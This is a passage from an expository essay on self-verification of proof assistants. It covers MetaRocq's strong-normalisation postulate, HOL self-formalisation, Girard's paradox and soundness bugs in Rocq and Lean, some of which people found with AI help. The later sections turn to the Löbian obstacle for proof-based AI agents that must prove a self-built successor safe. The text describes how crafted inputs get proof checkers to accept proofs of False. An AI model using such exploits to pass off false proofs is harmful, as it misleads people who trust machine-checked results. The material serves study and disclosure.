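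This looks like a technical point about running time, but it implies that the logic is consistent:

1. Suppose there is a term t of type False that uses no axioms and no undefined variables.
2. By strong normalisation, computing t ends in some term v that cannot compute any further.
3. Computation preserves types, so v also has type False.
4. A finished term of such a type begins with one of the type's constructors, just as a finished natural number is 0 or a successor.
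5. False has no constructors, so there is no such v, and therefore no such t.

Rocq can carry out this argument about its own rules. If it also proved strong normalisation, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem excludes unless Rocq is inconsistent. (Sozeau and colleagues mention in the 2020 paper that the literature has no precise version of Gödel's theorem for this type theory, though they expect it to apply.)

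The postulate of strong normalisation rules out more than contradictions. The theory N, which has the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, proves "some number codes a proof of 0=1" although no number does. Suppose that Rocq, without added axioms, proved that some number has a machine-checkable property. By the same argument, computing the proof would yield a specific number and a finished proof that it has the property, and running the check on that number would succeed. So if strong normalisation holds, Rocq without axioms does not prove false statements of this kind.

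Adding the postulate doesn't risk the inconsistency that arises when a theory asserts its own soundness, because the postulate yields consistency only for Rocq *without* axioms. Step 4 fails for terms that use an axiom, since an axiom has no definition to unfold and computation can get stuck on it. Rocq with the postulate therefore proves that plain Rocq is consistent, but this argument does not show that Rocq with the postulate is consistent. Rocq with the postulate is related to plain Rocq roughly as T₁, the theory that adds the soundness schema for T, is related to T.

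Bruno Barras's proof of strong normalisation for a large fragment of the theory independently supports the postulate. The proof uses a set theory with very large sets (inaccessible cardinals). Rocq's types have types of their own, arranged in levels called universes, and Sozeau explains that one can only hope to prove a theory with n universes consistent in a theory with n+1 universes. Rocq has no highest universe, so it has no extra level from which to treat all the others at once.

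### From trusted code to trusted theory

Sozeau and colleagues describe their result as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base. A trusted code base is the software that has to work correctly for the results to be right. For Rocq, it consists of the OCaml compiler, the system that runs the compiled program, and the kernel, which Rocq's developers have written and revised over more than 35 years. A trusted theory base is the rules of the logic and whatever one assumes about them. With a verified checker, someone relying on a Rocq proof no longer needs to trust the checker's code, but still has to trust the rules.

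The rules are much shorter. According to Tabareau and colleagues, the definitions of typing, computation and the comparison of types take up about 1,000 lines. The proofs about them are enormous: the project had more than 50,000 lines in 2020 and about 250,000 by September 2025. About 150,000 of these lines develop the theory of the calculus, and about 20,000 deal with the checker itself. Much of the rest concerns the translation of Rocq functions into programs that run outside Rocq, because a verified checker is of little use if the translation introduces new errors. (Another 6,000 lines formalise Löb's theorem.)

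The list of assumptions has become shorter. In 2020 it included strong normalisation and several properties whose proofs were still in progress, such as the preservation of types at step 3, which the project has since proved. Apart from strong normalisation, the main item left on the 2025 list is the guard condition, the test Rocq uses to decide whether a recursive function always finishes. Roughly, each recursive call has to be on a smaller part of the argument. MetaRocq assumes that a test with certain properties exists, rather than defining one. For example, it assumes that a function which passes the test still passes after some computation.

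This gap matters because a faulty guard test could make the postulate false. Suppose the test accepted a function f that takes a number n, calls itself on the same n, and is declared to return a proof of False. Then f(0) would be a term of type False whose computation never ends. Strong normalisation is thus partly an assumption about the guard test. The project has not yet verified the test that the real kernel runs, though Tabareau and colleagues list this verification as work in progress.

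The record suggests that trusting a theory is an improvement over trusting code. Sozeau writes that nobody had found an inconsistency in the implemented rules in 30 years, apart from a recent case in which a new axiom clashed with the guard test, whereas the code has produced about one serious bug a year. Sozeau and colleagues also argue that if one of the assumed properties were false, Coq would have a much more serious problem than a wrong type checker. This is true, but it doesn't show that such an error is unlikely.

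The formal rules must also match the ones users believe they are working with. A proof can be correct but about the wrong thing, as in the machine-checked version of Gödel's theorem whose formula for provability had the wrong meaning. A length of 1,000 lines helps here, because a person can read that much.

Rocq's ordinary, unverified kernel checked the 250,000 lines, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a wrong proof of correctness.

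### What one can prove without the postulate

Strong normalisation is a lot to assume for a result about a program, and most of the result can be proved without it. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (Lennon-Bertrand, 2025) studies the part of a kernel that decides whether two types or terms are convertible, and separates three properties one might want to prove of it. The paper uses a smaller type theory than Rocq's, with functions, pairs, natural numbers, equality and one universe.

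| Property of the checker | What the proof needs | Does this imply consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| When it answers yes, the two are convertible | Injectivity of type constructors | No |
| When it answers no, they are not | The same, and injectivity for terms | No |
| It always answers | Injectivity of type constructors and normalisation | Yes |

Injectivity of type constructors means that if the type of functions from A to B is convertible to the type of functions from A′ to B′, then A is convertible to A′ and B to B′. A related property is that a function type is never convertible to, for example, the type of natural numbers.

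Injectivity is necessary as soon as the checker computes anything. Suppose a function takes an argument x of type A, the rules also allow us to regard it as a function from A′ to B′, and we apply it to a term u of type A′. Computing the result substitutes u for x in the body of the function, where x has type A. This is correct only if A and A′ are convertible. But we know only that the two function types are convertible, perhaps through a long chain of steps, some of which pass through types that do not look like function types. Injectivity lets us conclude that A and A′ are convertible too.

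Normalisation implies that the logic is consistent, but injectivity implies only that not all types are convertible to one another, which is a much weaker property. One can therefore prove injectivity in a theory weaker than the one under study without contradicting Gödel's theorem. MetaRocq derives injectivity from confluence, the property that two different ways of computing the same term can always continue to a common result.

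Lennon-Bertrand also had to define the checker without first showing that it finishes. Rocq normally rejects such functions, so the checker is written as a description of a possibly endless computation, which one can run for any fixed number of steps. A checker defined this way could satisfy the first two properties in the table without ever answering. Lennon-Bertrand therefore also proves that the checker answers yes whenever a finite series of its own comparison rules leads to yes.

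So if normalisation were false, a checker of this kind might run forever on some inputs, but any answer it gave would still be right. That would not be enough to protect its users, because a right answer here means only that the checker has correctly judged whether the rules allow the proof. If the rules themselves were inconsistent, the checker would correctly accept a proof of False.

### Higher-order logic checked by higher-order logic

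HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL use higher-order logic, or HOL, whose types are simpler than Rocq's. It has a type of truth values, a type of individuals, and, for any two types, a type of functions from one to the other. Because types do not contain programs, a HOL kernel can compare them without running anything, and verifying the kernel requires no postulate about computations. The problem of consistency instead concerns the size of the sets needed to interpret the logic.

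In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, modelled most of HOL Light's kernel inside HOL Light. The method was to assign a set to each type and an element of the right set to each term, and then to show by induction on the length of proofs that every provable formula is true under this interpretation. Since some formulas are false under it, the logic does not prove everything. HOL Light cannot do this for the whole of its own logic, so Harrison did it twice, with a small change each time:

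- HOL proves that HOL *without the axiom of infinity* is consistent.
- HOL *with one extra axiom* proves that HOL is consistent.

The axiom of infinity states that some function from individuals to individuals never takes the same value twice but misses some individual. No finite set has such a function. Without this axiom, one can interpret the individuals as a set with a single element. There are two truth values, four functions from truth values to truth values, sixteen functions from those four to truth values, and so on. Each type is interpreted as a finite set, and all these sets together fit into one countably infinite set, which HOL has.

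With the axiom of infinity, the individuals must form an infinite set, such as the natural numbers. Functions from individuals to truth values then correspond to sets of numbers, and there are more of these sets than there are numbers. Functions that map these sets to truth values are more numerous still, and each further step gives a larger collection. HOL has a type for each of these collections. But an interpretation of the whole logic needs a single type large enough to contain them all, and HOL cannot prove that such a type exists.

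Harrison's extra axiom posits a type larger than the type of individuals such that, for any set smaller than this type, the set of all its subsets is also smaller. This is a very modest assumption by the standards of set theory, whose usual axioms prove that such a set exists. The rest of the proof is the same in both versions, except for a short piece at the end.

Besides showing that HOL is consistent, the interpretation shows that every arithmetical statement HOL proves is true, because its individuals are the natural numbers, or at least what the meta-theory takes them to be. HOL with the extra axiom therefore proves "if HOL proves A, then A" for every arithmetical sentence A. This is again the step from T to T₁, but here the soundness statements follow from an axiom about the size of a set instead of being assumed directly.

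The version without infinity concerns a weaker logic, and the version with infinity needs a stronger one, so one could object that neither result is about the system people actually use. Harrison replies that almost all the implementation errors in HOL systems involved renaming variables, and that such errors lead to a contradiction whether or not one assumes the axiom of infinity. A proof that covers the renaming code is therefore reassuring even if it is about the weaker logic. This seems right to me as a matter of engineering, and it also shows that the practical worry was bugs in the code rather than the existence of infinite sets.

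The other objection is circular reliance, since a bug in HOL Light might be what allowed the proof of its correctness to go through. Harrison answers that it would be a strange coincidence if a bug that nobody had met in any other work turned up in precisely this proof. He adds that HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a very different internal design, and so is unlikely to have the same bug. Neither answer helps against an error in the logic that the two systems share.

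Harrison left out the rules for introducing new constants and types. Working in HOL4, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added them in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a formal definition, and proved that every theorem this kernel creates is valid. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used that result to build a reflection principle for HOL, which a later section covers. Candle, a verified implementation of HOL Light, continues the work on verified kernels. Lennon-Bertrand counts it as a certified kernel and notes that dependent type theories such as Rocq's still have no equivalent.

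### Where finite models run out

Harrison's two results leave open where the stronger assumption becomes necessary. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL*, look for that point with a formalisation of about 8,500 lines in Isabelle/HOL. They study the logic, not a kernel's code. Like Harrison, they find that plain Isabelle/HOL can prove the logic without infinity consistent, using a model with one individual. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because a logic with such a model is too weak to contain arithmetic.

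One way to add infinitely many individuals to this logic is to add a separate sentence for each number: "there are at least 2 individuals", "there are at least 3 individuals", and so on. The other is to add the single axiom of infinity that HOL Light uses. Only the single axiom needs the stronger meta-theory, although the two methods seem equivalent.

The reason is that a proof has finitely many steps. A contradiction derived from the list of sentences would use only finitely many of them, and the strongest might be "there are at least 1,000 individuals". A model with 1,000 individuals makes all of these true, so they do not lead to a contradiction. Plain Isabelle/HOL can carry out this argument without constructing an infinite model. The axiom of infinity, however, is false in every finite model, so the same argument cannot show that it is consistent.

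The same reasoning shows that the list does not imply the axiom. Any finite part of the list is true in some finite model, where the axiom is false. Benzmüller and Kirchner also construct a model in which the entire list is true and the axiom is false. It has infinitely many individuals, but its function types omit some functions, including the kind the axiom requires.

Benzmüller and Kirchner argue that if the logic has both the axiom of infinity and the axiom of choice, proving it consistent requires a theory stronger than plain Isabelle/HOL. With both axioms, the logic can reproduce the core of Isabelle/HOL, so a proof of its consistency in Isabelle/HOL would also prove Isabelle/HOL's own consistency. They do not claim this for infinity without choice. The point at which finite models stop working is machine-checked, but the argument that going further takes a stronger theory is ordinary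 mathematics that they have not formalised.

The proof needs little extra strength. Seven assumptions about a universe of sets are enough, and every type in the resulting model lies within finitely many power-set steps of the natural numbers. Only the proof that the axioms are consistent needs the universe. Given their consistency, plain Isabelle/HOL proves the rest, including that the axiom of infinity has a countable model.

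### An axiom or a visible hypothesis

Harrison added the large type as an axiom, whereas Kumar and colleagues made it a condition of the theorem. Roughly, they showed that if some type with a membership relation satisfies the usual axioms of set theory, including infinity, then HOL is consistent. They proved this in HOL4 without adding an axiom, and someone who doubts that such a type exists can still accept the theorem.

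If an assumption H can be written as a single sentence, the two forms are logically interchangeable, since T together with H proves C exactly when T proves H → C. They differ in how much damage a false H does. If HOL refutes H, adding H as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent, and no theorem proved in it can be trusted, even those unrelated to H. If H is only a hypothesis, the conditional remains true but is useless, and everything else is unaffected.

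A conditional theorem can be proved even if its hypothesis is false, so it is easy to overlook that the theorem is useless. Kumar and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they wanted to show that their axioms for sets, apart from infinity, were consistent. The natural numbers provide a model of these axioms in which n is a member of m if the bit for 2ⁿ in the binary form of m is 1. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so its members are 0 and 2. But every set in this model is finite. If they had fixed it as their universe, any theorem with the hypothesis "there is an infinite set" would have been trivially true. They therefore left the universe open, so that HOL can neither prove nor refute the hypothesis.

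Explicit hypotheses also show which results depend on which assumptions. Kumar and colleagues need to assume an infinite set to prove that full HOL is consistent, but not to prove that its inference rules preserve truth in every model. (They call the second result soundness, but it is weaker than the soundness of a theory because it does not imply that a model exists.) Lennon-Bertrand likewise makes injectivity and normalisation parameters of each theorem that needs them. MetaRocq takes normalisation as an axiom and defines its comparison procedure by recursion on that axiom. Theorems about the procedure therefore formally depend on normalisation, even when they hold for unrelated reasons.

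Anyone who needs the conclusion itself still has to make the assumption. A program reasoning in plain HOL cannot get from "if there is a universe of sets, then HOL is consistent" to "HOL is consistent", because it would first have to prove that such a universe exists, which plain HOL cannot do if it is consistent. Benzmüller and Kirchner prove the conditional in plain Isabelle/HOL, then import axioms for a universe of sets to drop the condition.

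## Assumptions of soundness that turned out to be false

Nobody has refuted MetaRocq's postulate that every well-typed computation ends, but a similar claim turned out to be false even though it seemed to have been proved. In 1971 the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf gave a proof that every term of a theory like MetaRocq's can be computed to a finished form, but the theory was inconsistent, so the proof was wrong.

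### A type of all types

The theory in question, which Martin-Löf (1971), in *A Theory of Types*, set out, is very small. As in Rocq, a proposition is a type and its proofs are the terms of that type. If A is a type, and B(x) is a type for each x in A, there is also a type of functions that take each x in A to a member of B(x). A few rules cover building such functions, applying them and exchanging equal types. There is one axiom:

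V ∈ V

V is the type of all types, and since V is a type, it is one of its own members.

The axiom that there is a type of all types looks strange by itself, but *Polymorphism and the obstinate circularity of second order logic* (Pistone, 2017) explains that it follows from three attractive ideas. The first is that the possible inputs of a function form a type. The second is that one should be able to make statements about all propositions, so propositions form a type. The third is that propositions and types are the same things, so the type of all propositions is the type of all types. Martin-Löf also hoped to use the self-reference in category theory, where mathematicians would like to speak of the category of all categories.

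In this theory, falsehood is the type of functions that take every type to a member of that type. Applying such a function to any proposition would give a proof of it. Martin-Löf thought he had proved that every term reduces to a finished form, which would make the theory consistent, by much the same argument as for Rocq. It would also mean that a machine can always decide whether a given term has a given type.

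### Girard's paradox

In the same year, Jean-Yves Girard found a term whose type is falsehood. His construction adapts the Burali-Forti paradox, in which the collection of all ordinals would itself have an ordinal, larger than every ordinal including itself. Coquand's *Normalisation et relation ensembles/types* (2025) presents a simpler related paradox that uses trees and goes back to N. G. de Bruijn.

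A tree here is a root with a family of smaller trees attached, possibly infinitely many. A tree is well-founded if every path down from the root ends.

1. Let T be the tree whose branches are all the well-founded trees.
2. A path down from T enters a well-founded tree at its first step, so it ends. T is therefore well-founded.
3. So T is one of its own branches.
4. But then there is a path from T to T to T that never ends, and T is not well-founded.

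Step 1 relies on the axiom V ∈ V. Building T requires using the type of well-founded trees as the list of branches for a tree of that same type. This is allowed if there is a type of all types, because any type can then serve as such a list. But if types come in levels, the type of trees lies one level above the types that can list branches, which makes T impossible to build.

Coquand's version needs a built-in type of trees, which the 1971 theory does not have. Girard had to use orderings instead, which makes his version much more complicated. Computing Girard's term never reaches a finished form, so the term refutes the main theorem as well as the corollary about consistency. The corollary about machines was also false. In *Typechecking Is Undecidable When 'Type' Is a Type*, Reinhold (1989) used the paradox to argue that no algorithm can check types in such a language.

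Martin-Löf dropped the axiom and replaced V with a series of universes, each belonging to the next. Rocq arranges its universes the same way.

### How the proof could look right

Martin-Löf's method had already worked for other theories. William Tait had used it to prove normalisation for simpler theories. He defined, for each type, what makes a term of that type "computable", so that every computable term is guaranteed to have a finished form, and then showed that all terms are computable. Girard had extended the method to System F, which can quantify over all types but has no type of all types. Girard's proof is correct, and Martin-Löf generalised it.

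In the 1971 version, every type gets a package containing a collection of abstract objects, one object picked out from that collection, and a relation that holds when an object is a computation of a term. A type is computable if it has a suitable package, so the collection in V's package is the collection of all packages. Since V is a member of V, V's package must belong to the collection it contains, which Martin-Löf wrote was "immediately clear".

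It is clear only to someone who already reasons with a type of all types. Pistone points out that in set theory the step needs a set of all packages with a member built from that very set, and standard set theory has no such set. The definitions themselves contain no circle, because the clause for each type refers only to simpler types, so a reader looking for an ordinary circular definition would have found nothing. (Gottlob Frege's earlier proof that every expression in his logic denotes something did contain one, according to Pistone. That proof also implied consistency, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system in 1902.)

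Near the end of the paper, Martin-Löf came close to stating the difficulty when he remarked that the abstract notions in the proof are "essentially of the kind that are formalized in the theory itself". He was agreeing with a philosophical view of Gödel's, not giving a warning, and he did not single out V ∈ V. Still, together with the step for V, the remark is good evidence that the proof relied, in the meta-theory, on the principle that made the object theory inconsistent.

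Rejecting every proof that uses the principle it defends would mean rejecting Girard's proof for System F as well. That proof justifies quantifying over all types by quantifying over all candidates for "computable", including the one it is defining. Pistone calls this "reflecting circularity" and finds it in both proofs.

The two theories differ in how much of the argument about themselves they can carry out. Second-order arithmetic, which extends PA with variables for sets of numbers, can show that any particular term of System F has a finished form. If it is consistent, it cannot show this for all terms at once, as standard set theory can, because that would prove its own consistency. Pistone conjectures that the theory with V ∈ V can carry out the whole general argument. It would then prove its own consistency by a long argument that looks legitimate, without first deriving a contradiction.

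### What a self-issued certificate is worth

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if a theory of ordinary strength proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent and so proves everything.

The mere fact that a theory T proves a sentence S, even a reassuring one such as "the kernel follows the rules", is no evidence that T is consistent. A fact is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if T is inconsistent, a proof of S is certain to exist, and it can't be more likely to exist if T is consistent.

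People usually know more than that a proof exists. They can read it, and they may have their own reasons to accept its steps. The proof for System F persuades people because it can be carried out in set theory, which they trust on other grounds, and the evidence comes from those grounds.

The philosopher Michael Dummett held that an argument that uses the law it defends will not convince someone who doubts the law, but may satisfy someone who accepts it and wants to know what justifies it. Pistone observes that the 1971 theory makes such arguments look less harmless than Dummett suggested. Someone who accepted V ∈ V could have been satisfied by Martin-Löf's proof, and would have been wrong. Only the discovery of a contradiction in the theory exposed the error, and an unsound theory that is consistent has no contradiction to discover.

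### Kernels that accepted a proof of False

A proof assistant with sound rules can still accept a contradiction if its kernel does not enforce them. A recent bug in Rocq made Girard's paradox possible again. Rocq's universes exist to prevent V ∈ V. A user can switch off the universe check inside a module, and Rocq is supposed to switch it back on when the module ends. But the program kept two copies of the setting and restored only one, according to *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of software vulnerabilities. Rocq then reported that the check was on while its kernel left it off. In that state, Antonius Hurkens's shortened form of Girard's paradox gives a proof of False. The proof uses no axioms, and Rocq's command for listing a theorem's assumptions lists none. The entry, from August 2026, records no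 fix.

Another bug was in the guard condition, Rocq's test for whether recursive functions finish. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint via Unchecked Cross-Calls* traces the bug to functions that call one another. The kernel checked each function's calls to itself but not the calls between functions. It could therefore accept a function that never finishes, which made it possible to define a number equal to its own successor.

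Lean is a proof assistant with a type theory much like Rocq's, and in 2026 several people used AI to find faults in its kernel. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", made with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n+1 always leads to 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report. According to the developers' postmortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel generates an auxiliary type when a definition nests one type inside another, as when a tree contains a list of trees. The auxiliary type omitted parameters that the constructors never mention, so the kernel never checked what the user had put there.

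The proof fooled nobody for long. According to *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* (2026), anyone who reviewed it could see the cheat, and Kumar had used the bug partly to advertise a company built on the verified checker Candle. The post is about a wager on whether, within a year, a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

The notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026) record that, a few days before the Collatz episode, Patrick Hulin found a different kernel bug with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. In September the developers fixed three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026), all three need a deliberately constructed input. They therefore matter mainly to people who check proofs from sources they do not trust, who now include anyone who asks an AI system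 for a proof and reads only the statement.

### Checking again with another kernel

The usual protection is to have a second, independently written kernel check the finished proof. Such kernels for Lean include nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean itself. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes how a large algebra collaboration ran lean4lean on its results, and the collaboration believed it was the first to use the program this way.

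If two kernels have unrelated bugs, a false proof has to exploit both bugs to pass both kernels, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. Kumar's disproof passed the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting a different bug in each. The official kernel failed to inspect a term, and the old nanoda wrongly accepted the same term. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

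How much a second kernel helps depends on how independent it really is, and the record for Lean is mixed:

| Fault in the official kernel | Other kernels |
|---|---|
| Did not check unused parameters in nested types | Current nanoda rejects the proof; lean4lean had the same fault |
| Let the result of a comparison depend on earlier comparisons | nanoda catches both known exploits |
| Failed to reject some terms whose type it could not work out | nanoda accepted the false proof too; lean4lean probably does not have the fault |
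| Let a memory counter overflow | Kernels that do not run on Lean's own runtime system were unaffected |

In the first row, lean4lean was affected because its handling of these types is ported from the official code. It is also written in Lean, so it needs Lean's runtime system, which failed in the last row. *Lean4Lean* (2024) concedes that there are reasons not to write a truly independent checker in Lean.

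A second checker must also derive rules itself rather than trust the ones in the file it checks. In Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, a file defines the natural numbers with a false rule for recursion. A correct checker constructs the rule from the definition and compares it with the one in the file. If a checker mistakenly compares the file's rule with itself, it finds a match and accepts a proof of False.

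Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a separate checker called coqchk. According to *critical-bugs.md*, the developers' list of serious faults, Enrico Tassi ran coqchk on a large mathematical library and discovered that compiled files were leaving out some constraints on universes. The developers judged that users could have exploited this bug by mistake. Other bugs on the list were in both coqchk and the kernel.

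Checking a proof with more kernels will not expose a false axiom or an inconsistent set of rules, because every correct kernel for a system applies the same rules and axioms. If V ∈ V were one of the rules, they would all accept Girard's term. The Coq list includes milder examples. The axioms in Coq's library of real numbers were once inconsistent with an optional setting that lets definitions in the type Set quantify over Set itself, and the guard condition turned out to conflict with the principle that equivalent propositions are equal.

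Even if every kernel accepts a Lean proof, its correctness depends on Lean's type theory. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), consistency is enough to make a proved theorem true if it is Π₁, like Fermat's last theorem, but other theorems need soundness. Mario Carneiro has shown that Lean's theory is consistent if standard set theory with inaccessible cardinals is. The remaining doubt is about set theory, where people have been looking for contradictions for much longer.

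## An agent that must prove its successor safe

People who use Rocq or Lean can decide for themselves how far to trust the system, and they can ignore a theorem that looks wrong. A machine that may act only on what it has proved has no such discretion. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that, on the most obvious design, such a machine cannot approve building another machine like itself.

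### The rule and the step that fails

Suppose an agent A operates the gates of a reservoir, and the reservoir is safe as long as nobody touches them. A reasons in a theory T that describes the reservoir correctly. For any action b, let G(b) be the sentence "doing b leaves the reservoir safe". A's one rule is to do b only after proving G(b) in T.

One thing A could do is build a successor B, a faster machine with the same theory, goal and rule, and put B in charge. The rule covers this act too, so A must first prove that it leaves the reservoir safe. The natural argument goes like this:

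1. Suppose B does some act b.
2. B follows the rule, so B has found a proof of G(b) in T. Hence □G(b).
3. Therefore G(b).
4. Since b could be any act, everything B does leaves the reservoir safe.

A can establish step 2 by reading B's program. Step 3 needs the soundness of B's theory, in the form "for every b, □G(b) → G(b)", which is an instance of uniform reflection for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves □G(b) → G(b) for a particular b only if it proves G(b). If T proved the general statement, it would therefore prove that every act is safe, including opening all the gates during a flood. T also proves that this act is not safe, so T would be inconsistent.

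So if T is consistent, A cannot finish the argument and is not allowed to build B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It also arises when A considers rewriting its own program, or even leaving itself switched on, if that counts as an action it must justify. In *Understanding Trust*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski treats results in this area as theorems about trust between "agent-moments", which may or may not belong to the same agent.

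Giving A the missing premise as an axiom about its own theory would be worse than leaving it out. The resulting theory would be like U, which asserts its own soundness and is inconsistent. An agent reasoning in U can prove that any act is permitted, so its rule no longer restrains it.

### Acts that A cannot predict

A cannot avoid step 3 by checking B's possible acts one at a time. Suppose B can only press a green button, which is harmless, or a red one, which floods the valley. T proves G(green) and refutes G(red). To show that B will not press the red button, A could try to prove that T does not prove G(red). But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that T does not prove G(red) would also prove that T is consistent, which A cannot do by Gödel's second theorem. A therefore knows that the red button is harmful but cannot rule out, from B's rule alone, that B will press it.

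A can avoid this problem if B is simple enough to simulate. A runs through B's program, sees that it finds the proof of G(green) and presses the green button, and doesn't need to know whether T is sound. But this only works if A can predict B's actions, and people usually build a faster machine to find actions that A could not find itself.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to *New report* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent therefore has to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms. In the reservoir example, A knows b only as "some act for which B has found a proof", so A has only □G(b) to reason from and needs step 3 to reach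 G(b).

Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real AI systems would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They used a proof-based model because it seemed the best formal account of abstract reasoning available at the time. The usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not respect the Vingean principle. The Löbian obstacle is thus a theorem about one kind of idealised agent.

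### A chain of weaker successors

A can approve B if B reasons in a weaker theory. Suppose A reasons in T+1, which is T together with uniform reflection for T, and B reasons in T. Step 3 then needs "for every b, □_T G(b) → G(b)", which is an axiom of T+1, so A may build B. But B cannot approve another agent that also reasons in T.

Designers who want more generations can start higher. An agent in T+3 can build one in T+2, which can build one in T+1, which can build one in T. However high they start, each replacement uses up one step. A machine that began with T+1,000,000 and replaced itself a thousand times a day would be down to T in less than three years. (If T is PA, the descent can go a little further, because PA proves uniform reflection for any finite set of its own axioms. Each such set is weaker than PA.)

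Each generation can also prove fewer theorems than the last. For example, PA+1 proves that all Goodstein sequences end, but PA does not. If the safety of some act depended on that fact, an agent that reasons in PA+1 could do it, but its successor in PA could not. This is an odd kind of self-improvement, since the successor may be much faster but is allowed to do less.

The chain is also only as trustworthy as T. If T were N, the theory with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the first agent to use N+1 would have an inconsistent theory and could justify anything. If T were PA plus the (almost certainly false) axiom that ZFC is inconsistent, no contradiction would appear anywhere in the chain, and each agent would approve a successor that shared its false belief. The next section covers designs in which the chain never reaches a bottom.

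### Four cases where the machine ought to be able to act

The rule also seems too strict in cases other than building a successor. Weaver considers a machine M that is allowed to take some action once it has proved a sentence A, and describes four situations in which M intuitively has good enough grounds to act but is still not allowed to. Most of them come from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

In *naturalistic trust*, M has an assistant that reasons in the same theory. Suppose M may open a gate once it has proved A, the statement that the water will stay below a wall. The assistant reports that it has proved A. M knows exactly how the assistant works, but it can conclude only □A, that A is provable. M therefore has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

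*Reflective trust* concerns proofs that M could find on its own but could never write down. Suppose A says that the Goodstein sequence starting from a tower of 10^100 twos comes to an end. A reasonably short argument in PA shows that Gentzen's recipe yields a proof of this. That proof has a separate part for each level of the tower, so no machine could ever finish writing it. M knows that the proof exists but is not permitted to act on that knowledge.

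The third case, *reflectively coherent trust*, involves a general statement. Suppose M has to prove that the wall will hold on every future day, written "for every n, A(n)", and has proved "for every n, □A(n)". M may still be unable to prove the first statement, and this time more computing power would not help, because there may be no proof to find. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether someone could design a theory that always proves "for every n, A(n)" when it proves "for every n, □A(n)". Weaver answers that no consistent theory of ordinary strength can do so. Such a theory already proves that every instance of its own consistency is provable, so with this property it would also prove its own consistency.

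The logician Cameron Freer suggested Weaver's form of *disjunctive trust*, in which M has proved "A or □A" but has proved neither A nor □A on its own. For example, a logbook entry might show that somebody either inspected the wall or proved from the plans that it would hold. The wall will hold either way, but M does not know which was done.

There is a purely arithmetical example as well. Every theory T of the kind considered here proves

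Con(T) or □Con(T),

because if T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(T). If T is sound, it proves neither half. Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of Con(T). T also proves its own version of that theorem, by which □Con(T) implies □(0=1), so a proof of □Con(T) would lead T to the false conclusion that it is inconsistent.

### Changing the licence instead of the theory

One way to help M is to leave T as it is and relax the rule. M could accept □A as a licence wherever it now accepts A. M could then rely on the assistant's report and act on a proof too long to write down, which deals with the first two cases.

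This is safe as long as T never proves that a proof exists when none does. The same condition applies to the rule that lets a theory assert A once it has proved □A. A machine reasoning in N would be permitted to do anything, whereas under the original rule the false axiom in N might never have affected a decision about gates.

M could also accept □□A, □□□A and so on. This needs no additional assumption. If T proves □□A and never proves a false claim that a proof exists, then T proves □A, and by the same reasoning it proves A.

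But accepting any number of boxes does not solve disjunctive trust. T proves "Con(T) or □Con(T)", and if T is sound, it does not prove Con(T) with any number of boxes in front. (For some sentences there is no difficulty. If A says that some computation ends with a certain result, T proves A → □A, so "A or □A" gives M a proof of □A.)

It doesn't solve reflectively coherent trust either. The relaxed rule would let M act on □(for every n, A(n)), where a single proof covers all the days. But M has only "for every n, □A(n)", which may involve a different proof for each day.

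This is also why the relaxed rule does not let the reservoir agent, A, build its successor, B. A can prove "for every b, if B does b, then □G(b)", where the box applies only to G(b). To be allowed to build B, A must prove "for every b, if B does b, then G(b)", and the relaxed rule only allows extra boxes in front of that whole sentence.

Weaver considers the more drastic rule of ignoring boxes wherever they occur, so that a sentence counts as a licence for whatever remains without them. This fails because a true theorem can become false when it loses its boxes. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent". Without the provability claim, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", which implies that PA is inconsistent. Löb's theorem is even worse for the rule, because T proves □(□A → A) → □A for every A. Without the boxes, this becomes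 (A → A) → A, which is equivalent to A, so the rule would give M a licence for everything.

Adding a truth predicate to T would let M conclude that A is true whichever half of "A or □A" holds. But the new theory could do this only for proofs in the old T, not for proofs that use the truth predicate. The original problem would therefore return if the assistant had the same new theory as M. Weaver instead proposes replacing truth with assertibility, a weaker notion that a later section discusses.

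### Proving that a proof will exist

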